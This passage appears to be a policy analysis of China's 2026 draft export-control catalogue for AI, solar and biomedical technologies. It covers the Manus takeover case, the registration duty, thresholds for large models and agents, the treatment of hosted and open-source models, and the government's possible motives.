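The 2020 sale fell through, although American court rulings and a change of president also contributed. In the deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm, rather than selling it, to a new joint venture led by American investors. Chinese law also treats licensing a technology for use abroad as an export, so Beijing had a say in this deal too.

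In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine South Reviews, Rong (2026) describes how China banned Meta's purchase of Manus. Manus made an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The agent became famous in spring 2025, and that summer the company moved its headquarters and main staff from China to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments banned the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

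Beijing made the parties unwind the deal, but it stepped in only after they had announced it and the staff had been in Singapore for months. A research institute at Fudan University criticised the company's route as a kind of "bathing", in which a start-up washes off its Chinese origins before an American company buys it. Rong thinks the case did much to bring about the October proposal. Adding agents to the catalogue would let officials act when the technology leaves China, without waiting for a foreign buyer.

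### The draft list and the registration duty

The Ministry of Commerce (2026) published two measures in Announcement No. 48. One is a draft list of 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries propose to ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the proposed bans and licence requirements do not apply until the ministries issue a final catalogue.

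The other measure, a duty to register exports, took effect the same day. Before exporting any technology on the draft list, a company must tell the ministry who is receiving it, where it is going, what it is for and roughly how much it will earn. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October, and it lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Companies have to register when they:

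- transfer ownership of a technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
- license a technology in China for use abroad
- come under foreign ownership or control, if they own a listed technology
- receive a specific instruction from the ministry to register

The third case fits Manus closely. If an American company bought a start-up in Hangzhou that owned a listed technology, the start-up would have to register even if no engineers or files left the country. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), points out that the registration duty could affect investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers. The EAR do not treat a takeover in itself as an export.

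The announcement mentions no approval step, so a company can apparently go ahead once it has registered, without needing a licence. Officials will know about the deal, however, and can use other powers to stop it. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported a week later that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then completed open-source releases and licensing deals abroad.

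### Models trained on sensitive data

Two of the AI entries depend on a model's training data. China's Data Security Law of 2021 created a category of "important data", which could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or altered. A stricter category, "core data", covers the most sensitive matters of national security, the economy and public welfare. Neither category is limited to personal information, so a detailed map of the power grid might qualify.

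Under the draft, companies could not export a large model trained on core data, and would need a licence to export one trained on important data. According to Yuyuan Tantian, this applies regardless of the model's size.

The draft goes further than the American rule on bulk personal data, which restricts a model only if it exposes the records. Under the draft, a hospital in Boston could not buy a Chinese model trained on core health data, even if nobody could extract a record from it. This protects what a model has learned from the data as well as the data itself, which makes the control more complete but harder to check. Testers can ask a chatbot questions to see whether it repeats patients' records, but they can't list everything a model was trained on by examining its weights. Officials would have to rely on the developer's records.

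The restriction on important data has an allowance of 0.1 per cent. If this is a share of the training text, larger models can use more important data without a licence. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens could use 20 billion tokens of important data, equivalent to more than 100,000 long books, while a specialised model trained on one billion tokens could use only a million, or about seven books. A specialised model that exceeded its allowance could therefore need a licence even if it learned less about the sensitive subject than a large model that did not need one.

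In July, the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending key training data abroad, according to two people cited in a Financial Times report that OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises. The October draft does not go that far and instead controls models trained on sensitive data. Separate rules already require a security assessment before important data is sent out of China.

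### Three thresholds for large models

Another entry covers the core technology of the most advanced models, meaning their weights, source code and training know-how. Exporters would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- developers used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The United States used the first figure in its abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, and the figure has the same weakness here as a measure of ability. The other two conditions cover some models that the figure would miss, as these imaginary examples show.

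| Model | Parameters | Training operations | World rank | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sparse | 2.5 trillion | 10^25 | 30th | Yes, because of its size |
| B, dense | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 30th | Yes, because of its training |
| C, sparse | 1.6 trillion | 10^25 | 8th | Yes, because of its rank |
| C, six months later | 1.6 trillion | 10^25 | 12th | No |

Model A could reach 2.5 trillion parameters with so little computation if it used only 50 billion of them for each token and was trained on about 33 trillion tokens. The Diffusion Rule would not have covered it, because its training used a tenth of the threshold computation. The Chinese draft restricts it because the parameter test appears to count all parameters, including those the model does not use for a given token.

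Parameters are easier to check than operations because anyone with the weights file can count them. An inspector who found a leaked model could tell at once whether it was over the limit. But parameter count is a poor guide to ability. Model A ranks only 30th, while Z.AI says its GLM-5.4 is as good as some models above the limit with far fewer parameters. If that is right, the parameter test would restrict Model A, the less efficient design, but not the better GLM-5.4, which would be restricted only if it met the ranking test.

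Unlike a fixed compute threshold, the ranking test depends directly on models' ability and never covers more than ten models, however quickly the field advances.

But the relative test has an odd result for model C, which loses its restricted status because other companies, perhaps American ones, released better models. Its weights have not changed, so it is as useful to a foreign army as it was six months earlier. Dropping the licence requirement makes sense if the aim is to protect China's lead, since an overtaken model no longer gives one, but much less sense if the aim is to prevent harm. Model A would stay restricted even if it dropped from ninth place to 30th, because it would still have too many parameters.

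The top-ten test also needs a ranking, and neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian names one. A model may rank sixth on a programming benchmark and fifteenth on one for general knowledge. Exporters would also need to know whether three versions of one model take up three places, and which date counts, since a model could fall out of the top ten after a contract is signed but before the weights are delivered. A company could keep its model off the leaderboards to avoid needing a licence, though outsiders could still test it if it were on sale.

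Several existing models exceed the parameter limit. Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model in the world in July. According to Rong, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also have more than two trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong ranks it in the global top ten, so it meets the ranking test. The draft would have little practical effect on most of these models because their developers have published the weights. The exception is ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed and would need a licence to transfer abroad.

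### Agents and hacking tools

The draft sets more detailed thresholds for agents. Rong lists three abilities, any one of which would make the technology restricted:

- planning: breaking a task into a chain of at least 20 smaller ones with 80 per cent accuracy, and completing 90 per cent of those
- coordination: running at least 60 agents at once, with 85 per cent consistency and in no more than twice the time one agent would take
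- using tools: working with at least 200 outside programs, choosing the right one 90 per cent of the time, and succeeding 90 per cent of the time when a task needs three or more

These numbers mean little without a standard set of tasks. An agent may complete 95 per cent of the steps in booking a holiday but 40 per cent of those in finding a fault in a bank's software, and its developer could honestly report either figure. The planning threshold is also less demanding than it sounds. If the steps are independent, an agent that completes each one 90 per cent of the time will finish all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time.

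Agents raise a further problem because the buyer can replace the model after export. An agent usually consists of a language model and a program that gives it instructions, tools and memory. If a company exports the program with a weak model that completes 85 per cent of the steps, the agent is below the threshold and needs no licence. The buyer can then connect the program to a better model, perhaps an open one, and have an agent that completes 95 per cent and meets the definition, even though nothing the company exported did.

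A second group of agents would need a licence only if they could plan at least 20 steps ahead or run ten agents at once, and could also control at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds and beat more than 90 per cent of people at a standard game. Rong thinks this rule is aimed at military technology, since software that directs ten units in a game might direct ten drones. But it could also cover systems that Tencent and NetEase built to play video games. The companies could still sell the games abroad, but they would need a licence to sell the decision-making software behind them.

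The draft bans exports of high-performance agents whose main use is in defence, sensitive government work or critical information infrastructure. An agent that manages a company's invoices might need a licence, while a similar one built for an army could not be exported.

Two other entries concern attacks on computer systems. The ministries propose to ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The distinction is sensible because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities, but have less need for a program that keeps changing its code to avoid detection. It is harder to apply to general models. A model like Claude Mythos 5 can find a vulnerability and write code to exploit it, but it can also do unrelated work such as accounting. If its developer did not build it for hacking,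 it may not fit either entry.

### Installing a model abroad and using it from abroad

The Ministry of Commerce (2026) told reporters that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For example, a bank in Malaysia that wants to use a restricted Chinese model has three ways to do so.

It could use the model through an API. The weights stay in China, so the ministry does not count this as an export of the model. The same goes for apps, websites and other online software services.

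The developer could put the model in its own data centre in Malaysia to give the bank faster answers. The weights would then leave China, but a Chinese company would still control them. The ministry considers this risk fairly manageable and offers easier treatment, such as an automatic licence.

Or the bank could install the model on its own servers. It would then control its copy of the weights, whatever the developer or the Chinese government later decided. Installing the model this way is an export and needs an ordinary licence.

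The ministry's approach is easier to defend than the American order of June 2026, which treated foreigners' use of Claude as an export although the weights did not move. Under the ministry's approach, companies also know in advance which business they can carry on. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions of restricted models that run on a user's own device, which does not fit the general principle because those weights do cross the border. Presumably officials think that a model small enough for a phone reveals little of the original.

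The ministry's answer about API use mentions restricted models but not banned ones, so it is unclear whether a foreigner could use a hosted model trained on core data. Such a model might repeat some of that data in its answers, which would be a reason to forbid this use under the data laws, even if the catalogue does not forbid it.

Free use through an API also lets foreign competitors distill Chinese developers' models, and the draft does not control distillation. Chinese officials defended the practice in July, so they would have found a ban awkward to justify.

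### How the draft treats open-source releases

In the July talks, the ministry had also discussed limits on foreign users downloading Chinese models' weights, according to OODA Loop. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described options at that stage ranging from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. By October, the government had chosen a much milder approach to open models.

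The draft controls don't cover technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper. For new releases, the ministry promises measures such as an automatic licence, so that a company can publish almost as soon as it files the paperwork.

This resembles the American publication exclusion, except that a Chinese company would have to notify the ministry before releasing a restricted model. Officials could tighten the procedure later without writing a new one, but as long as licences are automatic, the procedure would not stop any releases.

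Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft also gives companies an incentive to publish a model's weights rather than supply them privately to a foreign customer. Baidu would need a licence to install ERNIE 5.0 at one Malaysian bank, and officials could refuse the application. If Baidu instead published the weights, making them available to everyone, including the American armed forces, it could expect automatic approval.

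Companies appear to have influenced the text. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had changed some of the AI entries since a first draft several months earlier, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. They now want clearer instructions on how to apply it.

### Safety, leverage or keeping companies at home

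The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Its main stated reason for the AI entries is safety. It says criminals or hostile groups could attack power networks or government systems with tools that write malicious code, and it wants AI to remain under human control. It also points out that other major economies control such exports.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as China's latest attempt to limit transfers of technology that matters in its rivalry with the United States. Rong describes a control list as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator quoted by China Money Network, sees the proposal as a sign that the US-China trade truce is fragile, and warns that Washington may retaliate.

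The timing gives this reading some support, because the draft appeared within weeks of President Xi's visit to the United States, after which the two governments agreed to cut some tariffs and start talks on AI. But officials had been discussing controls since at least June, so the idea did not come from the visit. The solar entries may also give Beijing more leverage than the AI ones, because Chinese companies lead the world in solar manufacturing, while a foreign buyer who is denied a closed Chinese model can use an American one or download Kimi K3.

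The draft's details best fit a third aim, keeping Chinese AI companies and their know-how under Chinese control. That would explain why a foreign takeover triggers registration, and why a Chinese company can put a model in its own foreign data centre more easily than it can give it to a customer there. It also fits the entries on chip design, which according to Rong restrict the transfer of designs but not sales of finished chips. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, says in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the catalogue helps prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies.

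Safety is a convincing reason for the entries on malicious code, but not for the thresholds on large models. Criminals can obtain published models most easily, yet the draft restricts their release least. A government worried mainly about misuse would test powerful models before release, regardless of who received them.

The controls are less certain to keep companies in China. The catalogue does not stop an engineer from taking a job in Singapore, although rules on overseas investment that took effect in July 2026 give officials more power over companies that move. Founders who hope to sell to an American buyer may now start their companies abroad, before developing anything in China that the catalogue could cover. That would be cheaper than moving later, as Manus did, and China would lose the company sooner.

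Yuyuan Tantian accuses American policy of dividing the world into blocs and says China's draft relies on objective thresholds that apply equally to everyone. The contrast is partly fair, because the Diffusion Rule favoured 18 countries, while the Chinese thresholds are the same for every destination. But the ministry also promises easier treatment for some exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Licensing officials will also know who each buyer is, and will probably treat an application from an American defence company less favourably than one from a Malaysian bank.

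### After the comment period

The comment period ended on 15 November 2026. By early December, the ministry did not appear to have published the comments or a final catalogue. Companies may have to wait months for the final version, judging by earlier revisions. The ministry's draft of December 2022, *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022), proposed 139 entries, and the final version, with 134 entries, followed almost a year later. The revision of July 2025 took about six months.

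The ministries could change the thresholds in that time, and companies will certainly release new models. Z.AI's planned GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, would exceed the size limit, and the global top ten may be entirely different by the time an exporter needs to consult it. Until the final catalogue takes effect, Chinese companies must keep registering their exports under definitions that the ministries may not adopt.
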